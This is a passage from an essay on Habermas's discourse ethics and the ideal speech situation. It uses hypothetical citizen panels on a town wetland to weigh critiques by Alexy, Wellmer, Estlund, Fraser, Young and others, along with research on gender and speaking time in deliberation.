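These requirements can conflict. A secret ballot would have let the tenants vote for draining, but the other ten members wouldn't have heard about the damp, so they couldn't have responded to it or changed their minds. Seating the tenants on a separate panel would let them speak, but the landlord would never have to reply to them. An organiser might avoid both problems by collecting objections anonymously and reading them to everybody, although in a town with only a few damp cottages, listeners may immediately guess who objected.

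Leaving names out of the minutes creates a different problem, because it protects the man with the holiday lodges as well as the tenants. The best arrangement is probably to make people declare their financial interests but let them keep their opinions anonymous.

Hammond describes three measures that mini-publics commonly use. Organisers choose members by stratified random selection to promote equality, provide information to support good reasoning, and employ trained facilitators to promote fairness. All three mainly serve the symmetry condition. A skilled facilitator can draw out a shy person, but may do harm by drawing out someone who has a good reason to be quiet.

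### The rules of 1983

In a 1983 essay on discourse ethics, Habermas used a different list. He took it from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, whose essay on practical discourse appeared in 1978. *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr, 1990) includes Alexy's essay and excerpts from Habermas's in English.

Alexy's rules allow everyone who can speak and act to take part. Each participant may question or introduce any assertion and express attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion, inside or outside the discussion, may prevent anyone from using these rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas meant these rules as a sample and never gave a complete list. He placed them alongside two other sets. One covers basic logic and the consistent use of words. The other requires speakers to assert only what they believe, and to justify an assertion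 when asked or give a reason for declining.

Habermas kept the equal chances to assert, to challenge and to express oneself. He added an explicit right to take part and an explicit ban on coercion. He dropped the equal chance to command, refuse, permit and forbid, along with the requirement that speakers be equals outside the discussion. A trace of this survives in the duty to justify what one asserts, but that duty covers only a speaker's claims, not her power over others outside the discussion. He also weakened the wording from "has an equal chance to" to "is allowed to".

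The change matters for panel C. The chair allowed the tenants everything on Alexy's list, and the landlord made no threat. To find a fault under the 1983 rules, an official has to treat the tenants' fear as coercion, which is defensible but stretches the word's usual meaning. With the early list, the official can identify the problem directly. Anyone assessing a real panel should probably consult the early list.

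Solum calls Alexy's middle group of rules "equality of communicative opportunity" and interprets it as including the earlier equal chances, among them the chance to make demands on others. On his account, the ban on compulsion covers offers of reward as well as threats, so it would also rule out panel B's compensation as a way to reach reasoned consensus.

### Why should anyone accept the rules?

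A person who doesn't already care about equality may wonder why these rules should bind him. Habermas answered that anyone who argues relies on them, and can find this out by trying to deny them.

The test checks for a performative contradiction, a conflict between what someone says and what he must assume in saying it. The standard example is "It is raining but I don't believe it." Both halves could be true, but nobody can sincerely assert them together, because asserting that it's raining implies that one believes it. Suppose an official reports, "We convinced the whole panel once we had sent the two objectors home." By saying "convinced", he claims that reasons produced the agreement, and the rest of his sentence contradicts that claim. If he had said "We got a unanimous vote", there would be no contradiction. The test therefore suggests that anyone who claims to have convinced a group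 must assume he didn't do it by removing the people who disagreed.

A sceptic can try to stay out of the argument. Solum describes Habermas's reply as a transcendental *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"). Someone who demands a reason for accepting that claims need reasons is already treating reasons as important. Habermas thought this applied even to people who have never taken part in a formal argument, because they too make validity claims and can settle a disputed one by agreement only if they argue about it. Solum takes this as a point about what the practice involves, not about what people are thinking. He compares it to arithmetic, where people who can do sums rely on principles that mathematical logic later sets out.

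This seems a fair account of what arguing involves, but it proves less than Habermas needs. The landlord can give his tenants notice without arguing with them, and he would contradict himself only if he then claimed to have convinced them.

The argument also covers the people in a discussion better than it covers everyone else. Twelve residents who argue seriously have to take one another's objections seriously, but it's much less clear that they contradict themselves by ignoring a thirteenth if they claim only to have convinced each other. The right to take part belongs to everyone who can speak and act, so it needs more support than this argument gives.

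The test supports only the weaker reading of the reciprocity condition. A landlord who sincerely discusses the marsh with his tenants has to assume that they aren't answering out of fear, but not that they own their homes.

Habermas used the test to identify the rules and denied that it justified them. But in the essay that opens Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, his colleague Karl-Otto Apel sets out to show that the basic form of this ethics can have an indisputably valid grounding, independent of any forecast about history. According to the philosopher Christoph Lumer, Habermas tried something similar in an early manuscript but abandoned the attempt. Habermas's caution seems justified. Chess players all presuppose the rules of chess, but this doesn't show that anyone ought to play. The same seems true of talking, even though it is much harder to give up.

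### From rules of argument to a moral principle

Habermas wanted to derive a test for moral norms from these rules, and he stated it in two principles. Under the discourse principle, (D), people can claim that a norm is valid only if everyone affected approves it, or could approve it, as a participant in a practical discourse (one about what people ought to do). The principle of universalization, (U), tests whether everyone could accept a norm's effects on each person's interests. In the 1983 wording, they must also prefer those effects to those of the known alternatives.

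Habermas compared (U) to induction in science. A hydrologist infers a general law from a limited number of recorded floods, although the records don't logically guarantee it. In the same way, (U) is supposed to let people get from facts about how a norm would affect everyone to the judgement that the norm is right.

To apply (U) to the norm "nobody may drain land if this would flood the neighbours", a panel would weigh the farmers' lost fields and the tenants' damp walls against the dry streets, and compare the result with alternatives, such as draining half the marsh or repairing the cottages. If nobody mentions the damp, the panel can apply the principle conscientiously and still get the wrong answer.

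Habermas (1998) wrote that agreement on a norm expresses both the fallible reason of people who convince each other and the freedom of people who make the rules they will have to follow. Panel C's vote lacked that freedom, whether or not the panel picked the better option.

In 1983, Habermas proposed to derive (U) from two premises. The first is the rules of discourse, which anyone who argues supposedly accepts. The second is what he called a weak idea of normative justification, roughly an understanding of what it means to justify a norm to people. The derivation looks promising because, if everyone can state their needs, question every proposal and withhold agreement without fear, a norm that needlessly sacrifices somebody's interests ought to draw an objection.

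A panel whose members all belong to one church could follow every one of Alexy's rules and still agree to keep the marsh because they believe that God forbids draining it, whatever this does to anyone's interests. The rules don't require them to judge a norm by its effects on interests, as (U) does.

Habermas could close the gap by strengthening the second premise, so that justifying a norm means showing that it is equally good for everyone. Then (U) follows easily, but a sceptic who rejects (U) will reject the premise for the same reason. The step from arguing to acting is also a problem, because a landlord can give his tenants a fair hearing and raise their rent the next morning without contradicting anything he took for granted during the discussion.

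According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither Habermas's critics nor his followers, with the possible exception of William Rehg, think the derivation works. Habermas gradually gave up the claim to a formal derivation and added stronger premises. In the 1990s, he also reversed the order, starting with a broader version of (D), which covers legal as well as moral norms, and inferring (U) from it. Kettner objects that this abandons the original project of showing that morality comes from the conditions for successful communication. If (D) is neutral between morality and law, the moral content has to come from somewhere else.

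Habermas then offered (U) as a hypothesis that we should accept provisionally because it best explains something we already observe. Gordon Finlayson and Konrad Ott, who are more sympathetic to this approach, both think it relies on Habermas's theory of how societies become modern. Amy Allen argues that this theory treats European modernity as a more advanced stage of development, and that discourse ethics inherits its Eurocentrism. A reader who doubts this account of history therefore has some reason to doubt (U).

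The wording of (D) also raises the question of whether anyone actually has to meet. The later version refers to norms on which everyone possibly affected *could* agree. Ryan takes this to mean that a norm's validity depends on how a discussion would turn out, whether or not it takes place, though real discussions deserve more trust than hypothetical ones. Some norms also affect people who can't attend, including those not yet born, so participants have to imagine what the absent would think. Critics reply that a real discussion then differs little from one person thinking the matter through alone.

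They may be right in principle. In practice, the ten members of panel C who weren't tenants would have imagined dry cottages, however carefully they put themselves in the tenants' place.

### Benhabib's moral premises

Benhabib considers (U) redundant. She would keep (D) and justify it through what she calls a weak justification programme, which openly assumes two moral premises. The first, universal respect, is that everyone capable of speech and action has a right to take part in moral conversation. The second, egalitarian reciprocity, is that each participant has the same rights to raise topics, make the various kinds of speech act and question the terms of the conversation.

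This deals more convincingly with the thirteenth resident. The panel should listen to her because she deserves respect as someone with a view of her own, whether or not its members would contradict themselves by ignoring her. It also explains more naturally what went wrong in panel C. Most people who heard about the tenants would say that somebody should have protected them, and few would object that the landlord's presuppositions were inconsistent.

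Benhabib therefore has no proof to offer someone who rejects her premises. A man who thinks that owners should decide about land, and that tenants' opinions count for less, can accept everything she says about argument and still disagree with her. So can someone from a community where elders settle such matters. They would need to discuss whether people deserve equal respect, but she has already assumed the answer. Habermas hoped to avoid this problem, but his derivation also needs extra premises, so her position seems no weaker than his and is easier to examine.

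Ryan suggests that whether the presuppositions of argument are unavoidable matters less than Habermas believed, as long as they give critics a useful place to start. A useful starting point is probably enough for the river authority. If it publishes a panel's vote as the considered view of twelve residents, it implies that they were free to reach a different one, and anyone can ask how it ensured that. It could avoid the question by reporting only that twelve people raised their hands, but then it couldn't cite the vote as a reason for keeping the wetland.

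## Can a group know that the conditions were met?

Suppose a resident asks the river authority how it knows that panel A was free to disagree. The authority has an attendance list, the papers it sent out, the chair's notes and twelve signed forms on which the members say they felt able to speak. Do these records prove that the panel reached a reasoned consensus? If it did, does it follow that the town should keep the wetland?

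The authority can use Habermas's conditions as a criterion only if it can establish that the discussion met them, and if agreement under them guarantees that the judgement is right. Critics have disputed both points, as well as the fallback claim that a discussion which nearly meets the conditions is nearly as good as one that does.

### Agreeing about the agreement

Checking the conditions seems to start a regress:

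1. A group may rely on its agreement only if its discussion met the conditions.
2. Anyone may dispute the claim that it did.
3. People can settle a disputed claim only by reaching agreement in a discussion that meets the conditions.

So the group needs a second agreement before it can rely on the first, a third before it can rely on the second, and so on without end.

In practice, the second agreement tends to have the same fault as the first. Panel C's members would probably have signed the same forms as panel A's. A tenant who is afraid to speak in favor of draining in front of his landlord is unlikely to admit that fear on a form he has to sign.

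The third premise is too strong, though. The authority can look up who owns the damp cottages in the land register without needing a panel to agree on what the register contains. People also don't have to treat a claim as disputed just because somebody could dispute it. They need to argue about it when someone gives a reason for doubt, and then they can argue about that reason.

Habermas accepted part of the objection. In *Postmoderne Konflikte um den Konsensus-Begriff*, a working paper on Habermas's dispute with the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, Melchior (1992) concedes on Habermas's behalf that no external criterion exists. In a particular case, people don't know whether they are having a real discussion or a sham one. But they generally trust themselves to tell whether they have been convinced or talked into something, and any participant or observer can compare an agreement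 with the ideal and question it.

In "Wahrheitstheorien", Habermas wrote that people who argue with each other can't avoid assuming that they are in an ideal speech situation, and that this assumption affects what they do even when it is false. He therefore called the ideal speech situation neither an empirical phenomenon nor a mere construct. The retired builder in panel A asked for the river-gauge records because he assumed that the others would change their minds if the records supported him. If he had thought that they were all controlled by the landlord, he probably wouldn't have asked.

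Melchior notes that a person does know from the start that a discussion isn't genuine when she is acting strategically herself, as Panel C's tenants were. So one tenant can reveal that the agreement was false, but eleven sincere members can't establish that the twelfth wasn't holding anything back.

A member who lost the argument may invent a story about pressure. Officials can sometimes check such stories against what people do, which is how Habermas thought we test claims about feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older article gives the example of a son who claims to care deeply about his parents but always ignores them. Similarly, if a tenant has applied three times to be rehoused because of the damp, officials have reason to doubt that he was glad to vote for the marsh.

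An investigation can therefore show that a discussion failed to meet the conditions, but not that it met them. People can still look for faults in a discussion, but they can't certify that its consensus was reasoned.

### Does agreement add anything to the reasons?

Suppose the authority could somehow be certain that panel A's discussion was flawless. The German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer argued that the agreement still wouldn't justify anything:

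1. A reasoned consensus is one that people reach because of the reasons for a claim.
2. If the reasons are good, they justify the claim already, and the agreement adds nothing.
3. If the reasons are bad, the agreement doesn't improve them.

Wellmer started out close to Habermas. Gaon (1998), in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"*, lists Wellmer's essay "Ethics and Dialogue" among criticisms by people who broadly support Habermas's programme. Holmes (2008), in *As objeções de Albrecht Wellmer à ética do discurso*, thinks Wellmer gradually moved away from Habermas, and that his objections to Habermas's theory of truth may underlie all his later criticism.

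The argument is convincing from a panel member's point of view. To decide whether the town should keep the wetland, she looks at the flood records and the farmers' accounts. She shouldn't count the panel's agreement as another reason, because if every member did so, each would be relying on others who were relying on her.

The philosopher Christopher McMahon found a similar problem in Habermas's principle (U). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes a weak reading, on which people judge a norm independently and turn out to agree, from a strong one, on which they judge it jointly. On the strong reading, each participant must suspend judgement until all the others have voted, so nobody has any reason to judge from her own perspective. Nobody could break a valid norm either, because departing from it would end the agreement that made it valid.

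So agreement can't be one of the reasons people in the room agree on. But Wellmer assumes in his second premise that people can tell how good a reason is just by examining it, and on most practical questions they can't. Arguments on these questions rarely prove their conclusions, so their strength depends on how well people have taken account of the relevant information and the possible objections. People find this out by presenting the argument to others who might object. The flood argument would have looked just as good to the ten members of panel C who never heard about the damp as it did to panel A.

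Agreement is also useful to people who weren't there. An official who can't follow the flood model has some evidence that it is sound if twelve people questioned the engineer for two days and none of them still objects. Similarly, the correct total of a long bill doesn't depend on how many people agree on it, but three friends who add it up separately and get the same answer have less reason to worry about a mistake. Their agreement adds no such assurance if two of them copied the third.

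Wellmer's argument therefore refutes the idea that agreement makes reasons good. Agreement is still evidence that they are good, but this evidence matters less to someone who can assess the reasons thoroughly herself.

### Agreeing on something wrong

Even a perfect discussion can produce misleading evidence. Equal chances to speak don't supply information that nobody has, and people who lack information can agree on something false. Before scientists traced malaria to mosquitoes in the late 1890s, many doctors blamed marsh fevers on bad air. A panel in 1850 could have met all of Habermas's conditions and agreed that the town should drain the marsh to get rid of the poisonous air. Draining it might well have reduced the fever, because mosquitoes breed in standing water, but the panel's reason would have been false.

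Shared values can be mistaken in the same way. If everyone in a town, including the tenants, grew up believing that tenants' comfort matters less than owners' property, they may hold a free discussion without anyone thinking to question that belief.

A defender of the criterion can make the ideal more demanding by counting only the agreement that everyone would reach if they could continue an inclusive and reasonable discussion for long enough. The panel of 1850 would have had to go on talking, and presumably experimenting, for another half century. This makes error less likely, but it also makes the criterion useless to any group that has to decide soon. And if the ideal includes all the relevant information and perfect judgement, it is trivial to say that the people concerned would get the answer right.

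The better reply is to accept that any agreement may be wrong. According to Melchior, people can still settle claims by argument even though their discussions fall short of the ideal, but they must give up claims to absolute validity and be willing to reopen what they have agreed, as scientists do.

An agreement can also be sound for the cases people had in mind but go wrong in a case they hadn't thought of. Wellmer emphasized this problem. Holmes explains that Wellmer considered every norm too vague to apply directly and thought practical arguments are mostly about how to understand a situation. For example, almost everyone can agree that people shouldn't lie, but they would make an exception for someone who lies to save a fugitive from unjust persecution.

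Habermas, following the legal theorist Klaus Günther, replied that the norm against lying remains valid in such a case. He argued that it only appears to conflict with the norm against harming others, and that people need a separate discussion to decide which of the two fits the situation. Wellmer objected that if people must discuss every new situation, there is little point in having justified the norm beforehand.

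That goes too far, since people who have agreed that nobody may push floodwater onto the neighbours start the next dispute with something in common. But the river authority shouldn't treat panel A's vote as permission for whatever seems to follow from it. Suppose a storm is about to flood a hospital, and the only way to save it is to open a sluice that will soak twenty empty houses in the lower streets. Panel A agreed that the town shouldn't move flood risk onto those streets, but it never considered the hospital.

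### How Habermas revised the theory

The marsh-fever example is especially awkward for Habermas's early theory of truth. If consensus in an ideal speech situation is the measure of truth, then by definition people in that situation cannot agree on something false.

It is less clear whether Habermas meant this as a criterion. Melchior insists that Habermas was offering an account of what people claim when they call a statement true, not a definition of truth or a test for it. Melchior adds that Habermas preferred the name "discourse theory of truth" because "consensus theory" had caused misunderstandings. But Melchior also quotes the remark that if everyone had equal chances, an agreement people actually reached would be a sufficient criterion, so readers had some reason to think Habermas was proposing a test.

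Habermas soon saw problems with the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never allowed "Wahrheitstheorien" to appear in English. Even an idealised consensus theory plays down the fact that a statement can be false however well justified it is.

Habermas also changed the role of the conditions. His earlier lists described a situation that people might bring about. His later list contains much the same conditions (inclusion, an equal voice, honesty and freedom from coercion), but describes what people have to assume in order to regard their discussion as a serious test of the arguments. Even so, into the 1990s he still wrote as if real discussions should at least come close to the ideal.

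He then gave up the consensus account of truth for a view he called pragmatic epistemological realism. On this view, the world makes a statement true, although people can describe the world only in language and can defend a disputed statement only with reasons. The panel of 1850 was wrong about the air because mosquitoes spread the disease, and further agreement could not have changed that.

Habermas kept the link between moral rightness and consensus because he thought there was no separate realm of moral objects for norms to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics want a realist account of rightness as well, while others think rightness needs no such theory. Habermas called rightness analogous to truth but, according to the encyclopedia's current article, never explained the basis for the analogy.

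The dispute matters less to the river authority than to philosophers. Even if rightness consists in what everyone could agree to under ideal conditions, a panel of twelve residents doesn't include everyone or meet under ideal conditions. Its vote is evidence about what everyone could accept, just as it is evidence about floods. These two questions are also hard to separate, because if the panel is mistaken about where the water would go, it will also be mistaken about who would suffer unfairly.

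### When getting closer to the ideal makes things worse

If no discussion can fully meet the conditions, it seems sensible to come as close as possible. Melchior mentions, as a practical benefit of the theory, that the ideal gives people a standard for improving real discussions. The American philosopher David Estlund disagrees with the view that real discussions should come as close as possible to the ideal, which he calls the mirroring doctrine in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (2006). He quotes the political philosopher Joshua Cohen, who describes ideal deliberation as a model that institutions "should mirror, so far as possible".

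Estlund's objection draws on what economists since Lipsey and Lancaster (1956) have called the problem of second best:

1. The conditions are worth meeting because together they let the better reasons prevail.
2. Whether meeting one condition serves this purpose can depend on whether people are meeting the others.
3. In real politics, somebody always breaks some of them.

When one condition has failed, meeting the others more fully may help the wrong side. Estlund compares this to the duty to drive on the right in the United States, which lapses if most people are driving on the left. A duty not to interrupt probably works the same way, since someone who waits for her turn may never get to speak if everyone else is interrupting.

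Estlund (2001), in *Deliberation Down and Dirty*, contrasts two meetings. One is an imaginary New England town meeting where residents discuss whether to spend public money on athletic uniforms for the high school. The officials are respectful, and everybody gets a fair chance to speak. People who got in with forged passes, shouted questions out of turn or disrupted the meeting with chants would be behaving badly.

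The other meeting was a real one, held at Ohio State University in February 1998. The United States government was considering bombing Iraq and wanted to win public support. It chose the location and gave CNN exclusive rights to broadcast what it called an "International Town Meeting". The organisers screened the audience, and only people approved by the network were allowed to speak. At one point the audience could hear a producer telling the moderator that officials' assistants wanted calls from viewers who supported the administration.

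Protesters apparently did everything that would have been out of place at the meeting about uniforms. One explained that if they had sat and listened quietly, people watching at home would have taken them for supporters of the war. By being polite, they would have helped create a false agreement in front of a worldwide audience.

Estlund thinks they were justified because the organisers had presented the event as a town meeting, which led people to expect that nobody would control what the audience said. Once the organisers broke that promise, waiting politely for a turn no longer helped different views get a hearing. Bias alone would not have been enough, since a president may give a one-sided speech without entitling anyone to shout him down. Estlund allows disruption only to remedy the fault, and within limits.

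The same can happen on a wetland panel. Suppose the authority chooses the witnesses and the chair politely rules that the cottages are off topic. If a tenant shouts, "Ask him about the damp!", he breaks the rule about taking turns, but the other members learn something they needed to know. A chair who silenced him would make the meeting look more like the ideal but leave the panel worse informed.

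This argument is easy to abuse. People who want to disrupt a meeting can usually persuade themselves that the other side cheated first. Chanting also drowns out people who have been waiting to ask a hostile question. Estlund tries to guard against abuse by looking for standards that don't depend on which side someone is on. He also asks whether it would be good for the public to recognise a more permissive standard, rather than whether a particular interruption did some good. These safeguards help, but somebody still has to decide when a meeting is unfair enough to justify disrupting it.

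Estlund mainly objects to applying the ideal to politics at large. He points out that even if people followed the conditions willingly, society would lose a good deal. A poet who owns a small press has better access to the public than other poets, and a film-maker may change millions of minds without offering an argument. It would be absurd to disqualify a wetland panel because its members had seen a moving film about bitterns. For formal meetings, he accepts that people should follow the ideal as long as most others do.

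Organisers of a small panel, unlike the protesters in Ohio, can also repair a condition that failed. A chair who hears about the landlord can stop the meeting and arrange a secret ballot. But people who assess a discussion afterwards can't simply add up points for the conditions it met, because a discussion that meets three out of four may be worse than one that meets two.

### Using the conditions to look for faults

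Despite these objections, we can still use the conditions in a more modest way, which Habermas himself came to adopt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we may regard an outcome as reasonable only if we have examined the process and found no obvious exclusion, suppression of arguments, manipulation or self-deception. This applies to disagreements as well as agreements. The authority's job is to look for faults, report what it finds and reconsider if someone finds another.

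As in panel C, a fault removes some or all of the support that the agreement gave to the judgement, but it does not show that the judgement is wrong. The following example illustrates the difference with invented numbers.

Suppose an official has no idea whether everyone affected could accept the judgement that the town should keep the wetland, so she starts at 50 per cent. If everyone could accept it, she thinks a panel has a 60 per cent chance of agreeing on it, since panels sometimes fail to agree on things everyone could accept. If not everyone could accept it, the chance of agreement depends on the discussion. In a fair discussion, somebody will nearly always object, so the chance is 5 per cent. Under pressure, people tend to keep their objections to themselves, so the chance is 50 per cent.

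Now imagine 200 such judgements, of which 100 are acceptable to all and 100 aren't.

| | Agreements on acceptable judgements | Agreements on unacceptable judgements | Share of agreements that are on acceptable judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair discussion | 60 | 5 | 60 out of 65, about 92% |
| Discussion under pressure | 60 | 50 | 60 out of 110, about 55% |

Agreement raises the official's confidence from 50 to about 92 per cent if the discussion was fair, but only to about 55 per cent if it took place under pressure, in which case she has learned almost nothing. If she hears about the landlord after she has reached 92 per cent, she should go back to about 55 per cent and look for other evidence. She has no reason to start believing that the town should drain the marsh unless she also learns what the tenants would have said.

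Consensus in the fair discussion gives more confidence because the members rarely agree on an unacceptable judgement, even though in this example they agree less often overall. An organiser who is proud of how often her panels reach consensus should therefore ask how often they would have agreed to a bad proposal.

The official usually won't know whether there was pressure, but she can allow for the possibility. Suppose that before the vote she puts the chance of pressure at one in five, whether or not the judgement is acceptable. The chance that a panel agrees on an unacceptable judgement is then 14 per cent, and agreement raises her confidence that the judgement is acceptable to about 81 per cent. A unanimous vote should also raise her estimate of the chance that there was pressure, from 20 to about 30 per cent, because in this example groups under pressure agree more often than other groups.

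This also deals with the regress in practice. The official needs only an estimate of how likely a serious fault is, which she can improve by checking the land register or talking to members privately. She doesn't need a guarantee that the conditions were met, or a second panel to provide one.

Wellmer's objection fits the calculation too. If the official has studied the reasons closely enough to be 99 per cent confident, a fair panel's agreement raises her confidence to only about 99.9 per cent, which hardly justifies the expense of convening the panel. She learns more from the panel's agreement when she is less able to judge the reasons for herself.

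The 5 per cent figure already allows for fallibility, but it may be too low. If everyone in the region has the same blind spot, even a fair panel might agree on an unacceptable judgement 20 per cent of the time, and its agreement would justify only 75 per cent confidence. A second fair panel would help a great deal if its mistakes were not tied to the first panel's. With the original figures, two independent agreements would raise the official's confidence to more than 99 per cent, whereas two agreements under pressure would raise it to only 59 per cent. But if both panels come from the same town and read the same engineer's report, the second may repeat the first one's errors.

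A fault takes away more support if it could have hidden an objection. If the chair cut off a birdwatcher who was about to describe the bitterns for the third time, she broke the rule about equal chances, but the panel probably lost nothing. Panel C's fault was much more serious because it silenced the only two members who knew about the damp.

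## Do equal rights to speak give people an equal say?

Officials can look up a landlord in the land register, but the register doesn't show other faults. Suppose the river authority convenes a panel E. None of its twelve members depends on another, and the chair invites them all to speak. In an hour's discussion, a retired surveyor talks for twenty minutes and a cleaner for two. The cleaner says the drains in the lower streets back up after heavy rain, and the conversation moves on. Ten minutes later the surveyor makes the same point, and the others discuss it until lunch.

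Everyone on panel E had the same right to speak, but many critics would deny that the cleaner had an equal say. In *Inequality is Always in the Room*, Lupia and Norton (2017) argue that deliberation can make a decision legitimate only if people really enter as equals and can express their ideas of the common good on equal terms. They think deliberation has limited power to make decisions legitimate even where the procedure appears equal.

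### Setting status aside

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser made an influential version of this charge in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1992). Habermas's history of public debate had described eighteenth-century coffee houses and salons where people of different rank argued, at least in theory, as equals. Fraser objected that people can't get rid of status by agreeing to ignore it. Those of higher rank have usually known the expected manners since childhood, such as how to interrupt politely, and everyone else has to learn them. She thought it better to discuss the inequality openly. If panel E's chair begins by saying "we're all just neighbours here", the cleaner will find it harder to point out that nobody answered her.

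Fraser's objection mainly concerns the last of Habermas's four equal chances, the chance to command and refuse. Habermas himself had warned that formal equality isn't enough without that chance, so on this point Fraser is asking for his ideal to be met more fully. But she rejects the idea of a single public. Pellizzoni (2001), in *The myth of the best argument*, explains that she sees several publics competing to define which topics deserve discussion, though she also wants a wider public where their members meet as equals.

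Lynn Sanders, an American political scientist, was more concerned with who gets a hearing. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), she drew on studies of juries to argue that inequalities of race, gender and class reappear inside a discussion. She added that listeners may disregard some people however good their reasons are. Panel E's cleaner spoke and was disregarded in this way. For Sanders, the equal chance to assert and challenge is the condition that fails. Under Habermas's list, everyone may reply to an assertion but nobody has to, so an assertion that everybody ignores has about as little effect as saying nothing.

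### Speech that sounds reasonable

People may also dismiss a speaker because of how she talks. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished between keeping people out of a discussion and letting them in but discounting how they speak. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), as quoted by Hammond, she objects that deliberation privileges "certain interpretations of what good argument means". According to Scudder (2015), Young and Sanders both held that allowing only rational argument favours people who already have power, including white men, and shuts out groups that rely on emotional speech or rhetoric.

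Young therefore thinks people lack an equal chance to express themselves, and that this also reduces their chance to assert things. A tenant has more work to do than the engineer if no one will write down "my son coughs all winter" until the tenant turns it into a statement about respiratory risk.

Pellizzoni, an Italian sociologist, similarly distinguishes two kinds of power. Power over communication is the power to decide who may take part, for example by excluding people as incompetent, uninterested or not citizens. Power in communication is the power to determine which language and arguments count, and people can exercise it without meaning to. He cites the dispute between scientists and Cumbrian sheep farmers over how to measure and handle contaminated soil after the Chernobyl accident. He writes that experts often can't understand what lay people have noticed because the two groups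 speak and reason too differently.

Power over communication violates the equal chance to open and continue a discussion, and power in communication violates the equal chance to assert and challenge. The second often leads to the first. If scientists keep calling a farmer's remarks irrelevant, the farmer will probably stop coming. But Pellizzoni doesn't condemn every restriction. A teacher who interrupts a student for wandering off the point is also exercising power in communication, and the rest of the class may welcome it.

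The political theorist Abizadeh (2007), in *On the philosophy/rhetoric binaries*, questions the distinction between philosophy and rhetoric that makes some speech look unreasonable. Habermas lets people express their feelings, but he also writes that participants in a moral argument don't give in to them. Abizadeh argues that Habermas's theory therefore treats rhetoric, speech designed to persuade, as strategic action.

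He objects that people can recognise a reason only if they share a vocabulary with the person who offers it. If they don't share one yet, argument alone can't supply it, because they wouldn't see why the argument matters. An engineer who has only thought of the marsh as a flood store may have to hear a reed-cutter talk about his grandfather before she recognises "it would be a betrayal" as a reason. So people need some persuasion that appeals to their feelings before or while they reason together.

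Abizadeh compares this to a criminal trial, where the lawyers on each side slant the evidence but the court may still find out the truth. However, a trial has a judge, and it goes wrong when only one side has a good lawyer. Abizadeh partly deals with this by also asking whether speakers are open to persuasion themselves, and whether people have equal chances to take part over time, even if they don't in every meeting. His last test, whether people have had equal chances to become skilled speakers and critical listeners, is hard to meet. If panel E's surveyor spent thirty years giving evidence at planning inquiries, a chair can't give the other members equivalent practice in an afternoon.

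### Who rejects the ideal itself?

Fraser and Abizadeh want equal participation as much as Habermas does. Young also wants to include everyone, but she considers the impartial standpoint a myth because people can't fully separate their public reasons from their own experience and the groups they belong to. Sanders comes closer to rejecting deliberation, at least under present conditions. She proposes an alternative, testimony, in which people tell their own story in their own words without having to work towards a common view.

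The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe does reject the ideal. Hammond reports that she thinks conflict is part of the nature of politics, so aiming at a rational consensus restricts debate too much. Hammond replies that such criticisms apply to deliberation as a narrow practice, but don't undermine Habermas's wider aim of resisting domination. This is a good defence of Habermas, but it doesn't help the river authority much, because the authority has set up just such a narrow practice.

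Pellizzoni's objection to the ideal of discussion is that some disputes have no best argument to find; he dismisses as weak the familiar complaint that real discussions fall short of the ideal. In "intractable controversies", such as those over abortion or gene technologies, he argues, the parties agree on neither the relevant facts nor the principles. They therefore have no common measure for comparing arguments, and the stronger side may pass off its own reasons as objectively the best.

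He still thinks some arguments are better than others, because some conflict with how the world works. If the pumping station fails, the street floods whatever anyone believes. He therefore recommends looking for agreement on what to do about a limited, concrete problem, even if people have different reasons for it. He acknowledges that once people stop looking for a common reason, it becomes harder to tell who is listening and who is manoeuvring. Much of the wetland dispute seems tractable by his standard, since both sides accept the river-gauge records, but the reed-cutter's refusal to put a price on the marsh may not be.

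### Speaking, being heard and changing minds

Researchers have used at least three methods to try to find out how often any of this happens. They can time how long each person speaks, trace whose arguments the others take up, or compare people's opinions before and after the discussion. The results can look contradictory if we confuse these methods.

Speaking time is mainly evidence of whether people had a chance to open and continue a discussion. An equal share of panel E's hour would have been five minutes each, and the cleaner used two. That is a reason to look more closely, though she may have had nothing more to say. Having plenty of time to speak also doesn't guarantee that others will listen.

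Whether a group takes up a person's arguments bears on her chance to make claims and challenge those of others. To measure this, a researcher has to check whether anyone answered the cleaner's remark about the drains, and whether the group credited it to her or only noticed it when the surveyor repeated it.

Changes of opinion are the least informative measure of symmetry. Everyone may come to agree with the surveyor in a perfectly equal discussion because the records support him, and the cleaner may go unheard even if nobody changes their mind. None of these measures would reliably have revealed the problem in panel C, where the tenants could have talked at length about bitterns without feeling free to mention the damp.

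### Who does the talking?

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker ran a well-controlled experiment on speaking time for *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012). Between August 2007 and February 2009, they put 470 people into 94 groups of five, in a small town on the American mid-Atlantic coast and a city in the Mountain West. They randomly varied the number of women in each group from none to five, and rolled dice to choose whether the group decided by majority or unanimous vote.

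Each group had to choose the "most just" principle for redistributing money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. They could, for example, let everyone keep what they earned or guarantee a minimum income. They talked for 25 minutes on average, without a moderator, and then voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track so they could measure exactly how long everyone spoke.

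An equal share would have been 20 per cent each. The table shows the average share of talking time in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

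Men spoke significantly more than women in five of the eight combinations, and women never spoke significantly more than men. Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke about 60 per cent as much as the average man in her group. The gap disappeared when four of the five members were women. Karpowitz and colleagues expected unanimity to protect whichever sex was outnumbered, because every vote then matters. Under unanimity, women in the minority did come close to an equal share, but a lone man took almost 29 per cent of the speaking time, the largest individual share in the table.

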